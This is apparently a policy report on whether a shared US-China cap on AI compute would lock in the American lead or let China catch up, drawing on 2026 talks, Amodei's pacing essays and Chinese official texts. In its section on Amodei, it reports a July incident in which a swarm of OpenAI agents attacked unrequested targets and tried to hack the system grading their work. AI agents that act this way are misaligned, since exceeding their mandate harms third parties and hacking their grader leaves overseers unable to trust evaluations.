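# Whether a shared compute cap would freeze the US lead in AI or help China catch up

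## What a shared compute cap is and where talks stand

A shared compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that the United States and China may each use for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No such limit exists. People who want both countries to slow down, so that research on controlling AI can catch up, sometimes propose one. The proposal meets two objections that seem to contradict each other. Chinese critics of slowdown proposals say that limits would lock in the American lead, since the United States has more computing power today. American critics say that a cap would hold back the United States while China catches up, and that China would then build faster once the limits lapsed. A third view is that a cap could leave both countries better off.

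Both objections can be right, because the word "cap" covers rules with very different effects. Suppose the United States holds 10 million standard AI chips and China holds 2 million (these figures are invented). A ban on adding chips keeps the American advantage at five to one for as long as the ban lasts, which is the Chinese complaint. A rule that lets each country hold up to 10 million chips stops American growth at once and leaves China room to grow fivefold, which is the American complaint. The 10 million rule can also justify each complaint at a different time. The United States still has nearly five times as many chips in the early months, but China may draw level some years later if it can make or buy enough of them.

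### Compute, and what a cap could limit

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. A country's chips differ in speed and age, so analysts often measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing power. The usual unit for the computation a task requires is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation.

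Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, the developer builds a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Many chips can do either job. More compute for training tends to produce a more capable model, and more compute for inference lets the owner run more copies or have each copy work longer on a problem. Better methods and data also let a developer get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a cap on compute would slow progress in AI but probably would not stop it.

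A cap could apply to the single training run. The size of a run follows from simple multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

A per-run limit caps the total computation used to train any one model. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% of full speed would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations (FLOP). If the limit were a tenth of that, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 10,000 chips would reach it in 90 days and a developer with 100,000 chips would reach it in nine. Both could train a model at the limit, but the larger developer could train ten in the same time or use its spare chips for inference.

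A stock cap limits the total AI computing power that a country may hold, regardless of whether or how the chips are used. A cap could also restrict growth, and its effect would then depend on whether the limit is a percentage or a fixed number of chips. If both countries in the invented example may expand by 20% a year, the United States goes from 10 million chips to 12 million and China from 2 million to 2.4 million, so the ratio stays at five to one while the gap grows from 8 million chips to 9.6 million. If each may add 1 million chips a year, the ratio falls to less than four to one in the first year.

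### Ceilings, lag and breakout

An equal ceiling sets the same limit for both countries, such as 10 million chips each. A differentiated ceiling sets a different limit for each by an agreed rule or ratio, such as 10 million for the United States and 5 million for China. Negotiators could also use grandfathering, which sets each country's limit in proportion to what it already has or uses. For example, if the United States had 10 million chips and China had 2 million, a 20% cut on both sides would leave them with 8 million and 1.6 million, and the compute ratio (American compute divided by Chinese compute) would still be five.

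Lag is the time the country behind needs to reach the leader's current level. If China in the example adds 2 million chips a year, it will match the current American stock in four years, so its lag in chips is four years. Its lag in model quality could be much shorter, since developers with fewer chips may use them more efficiently or learn from what the leader has already shown to work.

Breakout is a party's rapid build-up past the agreed ceiling after it leaves the agreement, breaks it or sees it expire. For example, if an equal ceiling ends when both countries have 10 million chips, and American suppliers then deliver 5 million a year while Chinese suppliers deliver 2 million, the United States will be ahead by 3 million after a year. If the delivery rates were reversed, China would be ahead by the same amount. Much of the American worry about a cap therefore concerns factories and power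 supply when the cap ends, which a chip count at signing would not reveal.

### Calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, made the best-known early call for a slowdown in March 2023. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI, for at least six months. The request did not depend on a deal between Washington and Beijing, and the laboratories did not follow it.

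More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. They warned that the abilities of AI systems might soon grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them, and they urged the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated development, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. As the Center for American Progress points out, the letter doesn't specify how to pace development, so signing it doesn't imply support for a compute cap.

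In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for safety talks with China alongside continued export controls, the American and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese critics see proposals of this kind as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed legal "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves and again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Treaty texts with numerical limits have come from outside government and the large companies, for example from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California.

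### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not outlast the change of administration in Washington. It attributes this to the channel being run by diplomats and security officials, without institutions that had both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them.

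A new round of talks grew out of President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Shortly before the September meetings, the state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions in a post. The talks should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies too. The Center for American Progress took the post as a signal of the official position. The first condition bears directly on a compute cap because the same chips serve both security and commerce.

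On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Late the next day, the White House released its account of the Trump–Xi summit in Washington. In it, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. It remained unclear what would count as an incident and what each side would have to disclose. A few days later, The Express Tribune reported that China had welcomed the arrangement (*China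 says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He did not list a compute limit among these aims. A week later the talks were still pending, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

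Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for lasting human control over AI (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The most specific result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is thin, because no written statement from the summit includes the understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) and neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen,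 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear from public accounts whether the dialogue itself also held a session in November.

The American government acted alone on compute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules so that Chinese firms could no longer easily rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in a television interview that sales of the newer Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them as the most advanced. AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's official summary of the meeting. Washington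 already limits Chinese compute without limiting its own, so negotiators of any shared cap would first have to settle what happens to those controls.

The next chance for the two presidents to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce expires less than a month later, on 10 January 2027, and tariffs are likely to take up much of the time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quoted a consultant, George Chen, who thought progress would be far easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

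Even with goodwill at the top, officials would struggle to run a cap soon. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both capitals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government, can make recommendations but cannot regulate, and China lacks a clearly empowered body for judging the risks of such models. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years that produces exchanges between experts and narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty. A compute cap would require more than that, because someone would have to count the other side's chips or check its training runs.

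### No official position on a cap

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of either government proposing or accepting a shared compute cap. A private offer is possible, but there is no published evidence of one. The nearest American idea, which the Center for American Progress cites from Reuters, was to ask laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-driven cyberattacks. The nearest Chinese suggestion was joint testing, and possibly regulation, of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. Neither idea would limit how many chips a country owns or how large a model it trains.

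American officials' statements about slowing AI development mostly suggest they would oppose a cap. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That reason would no longer apply if China agreed to a limit that the United States could check, though the Center for American Progress allows that the United States might still refuse. Trump was blunter in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Some members of Congress disagree, including the Democrat Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

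This report therefore partly reconstructs the American and Chinese arguments about a compute cap from what officials, executives and commentators have said about related proposals, especially pauses, pacing and export controls. Those statements are an imperfect guide to views on a cap. A Chinese critic of Amodei's plan is objecting to a package that keeps the chip controls in place, and might judge an equal ceiling without them differently. An American who rejects a pause may have in mind a promise that nobody can verify, or one that only American companies would keep.

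## The American case that a cap would help China catch up

American critics of a slowdown worry that a limit signed by both the United States and China would hold back only the United States in its first years. The same argument can be applied to a compute cap.

1. A ceiling stops the leader first. Under the equal ceiling of 10 million chips in the earlier example, the United States must stop adding chips at once, while nothing changes yet for China.
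2. The follower can keep growing until it reaches the ceiling. If China doubled its stock every year, it would get from 2 million chips to 10 million in a little over two years. A per-run limit works the same way, since a developer whose largest training run is below the limit can keep making its runs bigger.
3. Ideas and model outputs reach the follower in the meantime. Chinese developers can read American research, and they can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A limit on chips stops neither, so Chinese models could draw level before China's chip stock does.
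4. When the limits end, the country that can build power stations and data centres fastest gains most. If that country is China, the United States will have given up its lead during the treaty and will then fall behind.

The claims about the ceiling, the climb and the leaks concern the years when the cap is in force. Only the claim about construction concerns what happens afterward, and it could be true even if the other three were false. The United States might stay comfortably ahead until the cap ended and still do badly if China then built much faster. A permanent cap would remove the worry about construction but not the other three.

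As long as only the United States has reached the limit, an equal cap works much like an American slowdown that China has not joined. The public debate about one-sided slowdowns is therefore relevant to a shared cap.

### Officials who reject a slowdown

In September 2026, President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he also said that the United States was ahead of China and stressed the importance of staying ahead. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the same month that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. House Speaker Mike Johnson also cited China as a reason to reject a slowdown.

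A cap that verifiably bound China would answer Bessent's objection, but it might not answer Trump's. If the goal is to win, a treaty that lets China catch up fails even if both sides obey it.

The administration gives the US lead as its reason for refusing to slow down, but it is not doing everything it could to protect that lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, by mid-September it had not cracked down hard on chip smuggling through Southeast Asia and had held off on sanctioning Chinese companies that distil American models. One reason for the caution is that China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. The November rule on rented chips closed one of the gaps.

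### Amodei's September essay

Amodei shares the officials' fear of a Chinese lead but still wants to slow down by a limited amount. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

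He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now researchers can learn a great deal from the models they have. If slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, he wrote, they could use the time to reduce the risk greatly. He said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

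His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

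Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because if they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He reasoned that the Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that if they avoided harm, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

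So he wants to widen the lead as well as use some of it. His measures include restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, acting against smuggling and remote use of data centres abroad, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better against theft, and stopping unauthorised distillation. Kumari reports that he believes these measures could increase the American lead over the next three to five years. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks a wider lead could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

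Amodei does not rule out agreements with China before then. He would start with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, then move to required testing of powerful models before release. A global standards body might follow, and perhaps a mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Kumari, Amodei's condition for any such deal is either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. Amodei considers a broad agreement to slow AI development much harder to reach, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. A tight cap on total compute looks more like this broad agreement than the narrow ones, though he was not writing about a cap.

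### The November sequel

The sequel turned the first two steps into an outline for American legislation with five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* give the main terms:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
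- Evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This is the "speed limit" on self-improvement.
- The law would block the training or deployment of models beyond certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

None of the five restricts how many chips a company may own, and an American law would leave developers in China free to carry on. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* summarises Amodei's answer on China as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed three bills on chip controls.

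He also wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so he considered it "very substantial" that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead if it delayed the next model by the full 90 days. The actual loss should be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait, but it would recur with each new generation.

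The delay that Amodei hoped for in September is at least as long as this lead. If American developers reached a dangerous level of ability one to two years later than they otherwise would, and Chinese developers kept to their old schedule, a China that had been six to twelve months behind would get there first or, at best, at the same time. Amodei's plan could avoid this if the lead grew or if China slowed down too. But he expects the chip measures to widen the lead over three to five years, and the swarm he fears could exist within one year. That timing gives him more reason to want a deal with China than his remarks on a broad agreement suggest.

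He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," but that does not establish what he would think of a shared cap. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. As thezvi points out, the first seems to concern a pause that China does not join. The other two would also apply to a pause that both countries kept, but they are weaker objections to a cap that slows progress without stopping it.

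### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible worlds in the year when the company expects AI to become powerful enough to transform economies and militaries. In the one Anthropic wants, the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead growing. When an American company releases a model with strikingly new abilities in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. That lead would be long enough to allow the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September.

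In the scenario Anthropic warns against, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Chinese developers have kept distilling American models and renting American chips in other countries, and the United States has loosened its controls. China then deploys its slightly weaker models faster than the United States does, in its armed forces as well as its economy, and the balance of power shifts in its favour.

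Both scenarios assume that China cannot make enough advanced chips for itself. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also assumes that clever methods cannot make up for missing chips for long. Finding better methods takes experiments that need compute, so an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in methods too. Anthropic expects this effect to grow stronger as AI systems do more of the research.

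Neither scenario includes a cap, but their assumptions imply what effect one would have. The commanding lead depends on American compute growing faster than Chinese compute. Capping each country's stock at today's American level would stop American growth without limiting distillation, making the near tie more likely. But if Chinese factories are as far behind as Anthropic believes, China could not reach the cap quickly while export controls stayed in force, which weakens part of the case against a cap.

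Anthropic has money at stake. Chinese companies sell models that compete with its own, often at a fraction of the price, and tighter rules on chips and distillation would hold those companies back. The September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted at the time. The sale, completed on 19 November, raised about $81 billion and was the largest on record. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of the sale, though Alberto chose to take its worries at face value. Postponing its own model is costly for Anthropic, which is some evidence against the marketing theory. The size of the lead also doesn't rest on Anthropic's word, since Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and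 China* puts China's best models "several months or more" behind, which is compatible with Amodei's range.

### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most direct reply to the American case, though it considers a slowdown by the United States alone. It starts from the research group Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The true gap may be about two months larger, because American companies often hold back their strongest models for a while before releasing them.

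The gap is so small partly because Chinese developers follow closely behind American ones. They distil American models, copy proven methods and buy training material once it has become cheap. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, the help would shrink because there would be fewer new advances to follow. China would therefore probably slow down too, contrary to the common assumption.

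Copying brings a follower close to the leader's level, but the follower must make its own advances to get past it. So leaks can explain how China might draw nearly level under a cap, but not how it would pull ahead.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American developers' compute would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so giving up a large share of compute loses less ground than one might expect. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. As a rough calculation, 16 times as much compute is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, American developers who gave up half their compute would lose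 a little over three months of it.

A long freeze at an equal ceiling would shrink the US lead more than such a cut. Each time China doubled its compute, it would close the gap by about another three months, and after four doublings the American advantage in compute would be gone. How soon that happened would depend on China's chip supply. The calculation also assumes that a past pattern will hold. If AI systems take over much of AI research, as Anthropic expects, a compute advantage and its loss could both matter more than before. ChinaTalk therefore gives good reason to think that the United States could tolerate a moderate, temporary slowdown, but much less reassurance about an equal ceiling that lasts for many years.

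### Power, buildings and chips

The fear about what would follow a cap rests on China's ability to build. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Anthropic lists "abundant and cheap energy" among the strengths of Chinese developers. American developers have long worried about power. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to help add 50 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2027 (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). That is roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors.

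Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though the counts vary with what people include. These counts are a poor guide to how fast each country could build more, but they don't support the idea that China has already turned its skill at construction into an advantage in AI.

The usual reply is that China is short of chips, and that more buildings and power stations would not help while the shortage lasts. Brookings attributes the limits on Chinese developers' compute to American export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of the largest of these developers, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years. Anthropic agrees that chips are the main constraint, even though it is among the companies that warn most about China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, called access to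 advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

This reply is convincing for a cap that ended next year. It is weaker for one that lasted ten years, because Chinese chipmakers would have that time to improve, and China could put up the buildings and power lines for the chips in advance. It also depends on the export controls staying in place. If China agreed to a cap only in return for American chips or chipmaking tools, the chip shortage that now holds it back could end when the treaty did, or sooner. The United States, meanwhile, could have chips but not enough electricity to run them.

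### What this implies for a treaty

Trump, Bessent and Johnson have so far concluded that there should be no slowdown, and so presumably no cap. Amodei's reasoning allows for a cap that preserves a US lead. Such a cap would have to set a higher limit for the United States than for China, and export controls would have to be kept out of the deal. Inspectors would need to detect a Chinese build-up before it erased the lead. The treaty would also need terms on distillation and theft, since a lead in chips is worth less if China can copy or steal American models.

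By the same rough calculation, if a doubling of compute is worth about three months, a four-to-one ratio would give the United States a lead of six or seven months before any leaks. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation now erases about half of the lead that American compute should produce. If that held under a cap, about three months would remain, well short of the one to two years that Amodei wants for safety research. Giving him that much time would require a ratio far wider than four to one, or much better protection against copying.

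A wide American lead also carries a risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A treaty that held the American lead to a known size could calm that fear, but China would have to agree in writing to stay behind.

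## The Chinese case that a cap would lock in the American lead

Statements by Chinese officials and scholars about export controls, pauses and American safety proposals together form a strong objection to one kind of compute cap, a freeze at current levels. No Chinese official appears to have published a full argument against a cap.

### How a freeze would work against China

In the earlier example, a freeze would hold the compute ratio at five to one. Part of the real American advantage comes from export controls. Suppose China would have had 4 million chips (another invented figure) instead of 2 million if it could have bought them freely. The ratio would have been two and a half to one. A freeze at five to one would therefore reward the United States for its restrictions and make China accept their effects. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) calls American limits on chips,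 chipmaking and cloud computing services a "three-pronged containment strategy".

A freeze would also be harder to escape than export controls. China can respond to the controls by making its own chips, and if it succeeds, the controls stop working. Under a freeze, adding those chips would break the treaty. To raise its limit, China would need the consent of the United States, which would have the most to lose from agreeing. The gap could therefore last as long as the treaty, even if Chinese engineers might otherwise have closed it in ten years.

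Chinese writers also think their side is catching up, which makes this a bad time to stop. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between competing answers. Chinese-made chips made up over 41% of AI chip shipments in the Chinese market in 2025. A permanent freeze would also deny China the time its strategy has relied on. According to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping's plan to beat America at AI*, Xi told senior officials in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua University compared China's approach to Mao's lectures on protracted war, in which a weak side wears down a strong one.

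A cap would harm AI users in China as well as the laboratories that train the most advanced models. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, reports that over 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by the middle of the year. The government's "AI Plus" programme aims to spread the technology through factories, hospitals, schools and public services. All of this uses chips for inference, so a stock cap would limit it. China has about four times as many people as the United States and roughly a sixth of the income per person. In the example, a freeze would leave about 29 chips for every thousand Americans and 1.4 for every thousand Chinese people, a ratio of about twenty to one. This is the basis for the claim that a freeze would deny a developing country the gains of AI, although China is unusual among developing countries because it has the world's second-largest AI industry.

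Finally, a freeze could leave China less secure. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that "certain nations and organizations" could use AI to find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. A country that fears American cyberattacks would be reluctant to accept a cap that permanently left the United States with five times as many chips to run them.

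This objection is much weaker against an equal ceiling at the American level, which would let China grow fivefold in the example, but China would still have to obtain the chips. If the export controls stayed and Chinese factories could supply only 1 million more chips over the life of the treaty, China would be allowed 10 million chips but have only 3 million. The dispute would then be about the controls rather than the ceiling.

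The case against a freeze also depends on China gaining ground in compute without one. Arena scores do not show that it would, since a developer can come close in model quality while falling further behind in chips. Fudan's researchers themselves note that private investment in AI is about 23 times as large in the United States and that this gap is widening. If Anthropic is right that Huawei's output will shrink relative to Nvidia's, a five-to-one American lead in compute today might become eight to one in a few years without a cap. China would then be better off with the freeze, however unfair it seemed. Chinese writers who think export controls are failing therefore have a stronger reason to oppose a freeze than those who think the controls work.

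### Official texts from 2023 to 2026

The Chinese government's position can be found in a few documents. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States was among its many co-sponsors. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. A year later Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China also issued a chair's statement.

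The most consistent theme is equal rights to develop AI. In the 2023 Initiative, the government wrote that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI. The UN resolution contains less about rights and more about closing the divide between rich and poor countries through training, shared knowledge and better infrastructure. The 2025 plan includes building data centres and computing power faster and helping poorer countries use them. In the English version carried by EIN Presswire, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for action on the "uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power".

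China still uses the 2023 Initiative's formula for participation: equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries. The formula reappears in the eleventh point of the chair's statement, published in full in Chinese in Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026). China has also founded an institution based on the idea. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement that created the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. At its launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. A compute cap agreed by two countries would be hard to reconcile with that principle, though it has not kept China from bilateral talks with Washington.

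China's language on monopoly has varied with the audience. In the 2023 Initiative, the government opposed barriers built through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", evidently referring to American export controls. The UN resolution, which needed American consent, more mildly calls only for a fair and "non-discriminatory business environment". When Premier Li Qiang presented the 2025 plan, he complained of a chip shortage and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and called for efforts to prevent "new historical injustice in AI".

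Chinese leaders do not dismiss the dangers. The 2023 Initiative includes commitments to keep AI under human control and to test systems according to their risk. The 2025 plan adds the sharing of information about threats. Xi said in Shanghai that governments must keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". The chair goes further in the eighth point of the statement, asking the world's leading AI companies to be prudent in research and development and to put the necessary guardrails on their models.

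But that request is the closest any of these texts comes to a limit, and it has no number, deadline or penalty. None of them accepts a ceiling on compute or what models can do. In the fifth point of the chair's statement, the conference favoured large new computing clusters in regions rich in renewable energy.

None of the official texts rules out a cap on the right terms either, though they don't show that Chinese leaders want one. The phrase "equal rules" could support an equal ceiling but would be hard to reconcile with grandfathering. China's negotiators could also argue that an equal right to develop AI is worth little under an equal ceiling if only one side can buy the best chips.

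### The reaction in September 2026

Several Chinese voices criticised American AI policy around the time of Amodei's September essay. They differed in authority, and not all were responding to him.

The Foreign Ministry replied to the essay on 14 September, two days after it appeared. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026), he argued for AI development that is open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone. The reply did not address whether China would accept a limit that also applied to the United States.

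The Commerce Ministry made its sharper remarks before the essay appeared. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, presents the charge of "technological hegemony" as the ministry's judgment of Amodei. But People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates very similar words to 9 September, when the ministry was rejecting American accusations about distillation. A spokesperson said that Washington was pursuing a "computing power monopoly", and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for distillation. The spokesperson also said China was willing to discuss AI risks on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. The statement is good evidence of the ministry's view of American control of chips, though not of its view of a slowdown.

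Chen's essay appeared on 13 September, the day after Amodei's. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no mention in it of the calls to slow down and no sign that the timing was coordinated. Chen warned that countries ahead in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls and "monopolise" industry standards. He also wanted China to quickly build a system for controlling AI risks. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI a "strategic industry" and says China should mobilise resources nationwide for it, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. The minister wants both faster progress and tighter control of the risks, so he might accept some rules on dangerous uses, but nothing in his essay suggests he would support a cap on chips.

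The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from an editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper known for its nationalist tone. The editorial described Amodei's essay as a safety proposal "packed with containment provisions targeting China". According to Exame, the newspaper saw his real aim as preserving American dominance by containing Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. Of the September texts, the editorial is the closest to the lock-in argument. It may reflect official thinking, but it does not commit the government as a ministry's statement does.

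Global Times also interviewed experts, who criticised both Amodei's plan and his motives. According to People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing AI will need China's cooperation while seeking to slow China down and widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought that describing AI as decisive for national security raises an AI company's value and keeps out competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic was protecting itself from cheaper Chinese models. Even if Liu and Xiao are right about the commercial motives, a compute cap could still be fair to China.

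Two days later Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, put the national argument most plainly. Once it becomes harder to stay ahead, he said, "you want everyone else to slow down" (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). He also predicted that no company would slow down itself. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks counts against that prediction, although a short delay by one company doesn't show that American developers would accept years of limits. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said in the same article that Americans assume others would hold them down if given the chance, because that is what Americans would do themselves.

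An American decision in June had made such suspicion easier to understand, because it restricted access to AI by nationality. According to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the US government cited security when it told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its advanced models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check who its users were, so it withdrew the models worldwide.

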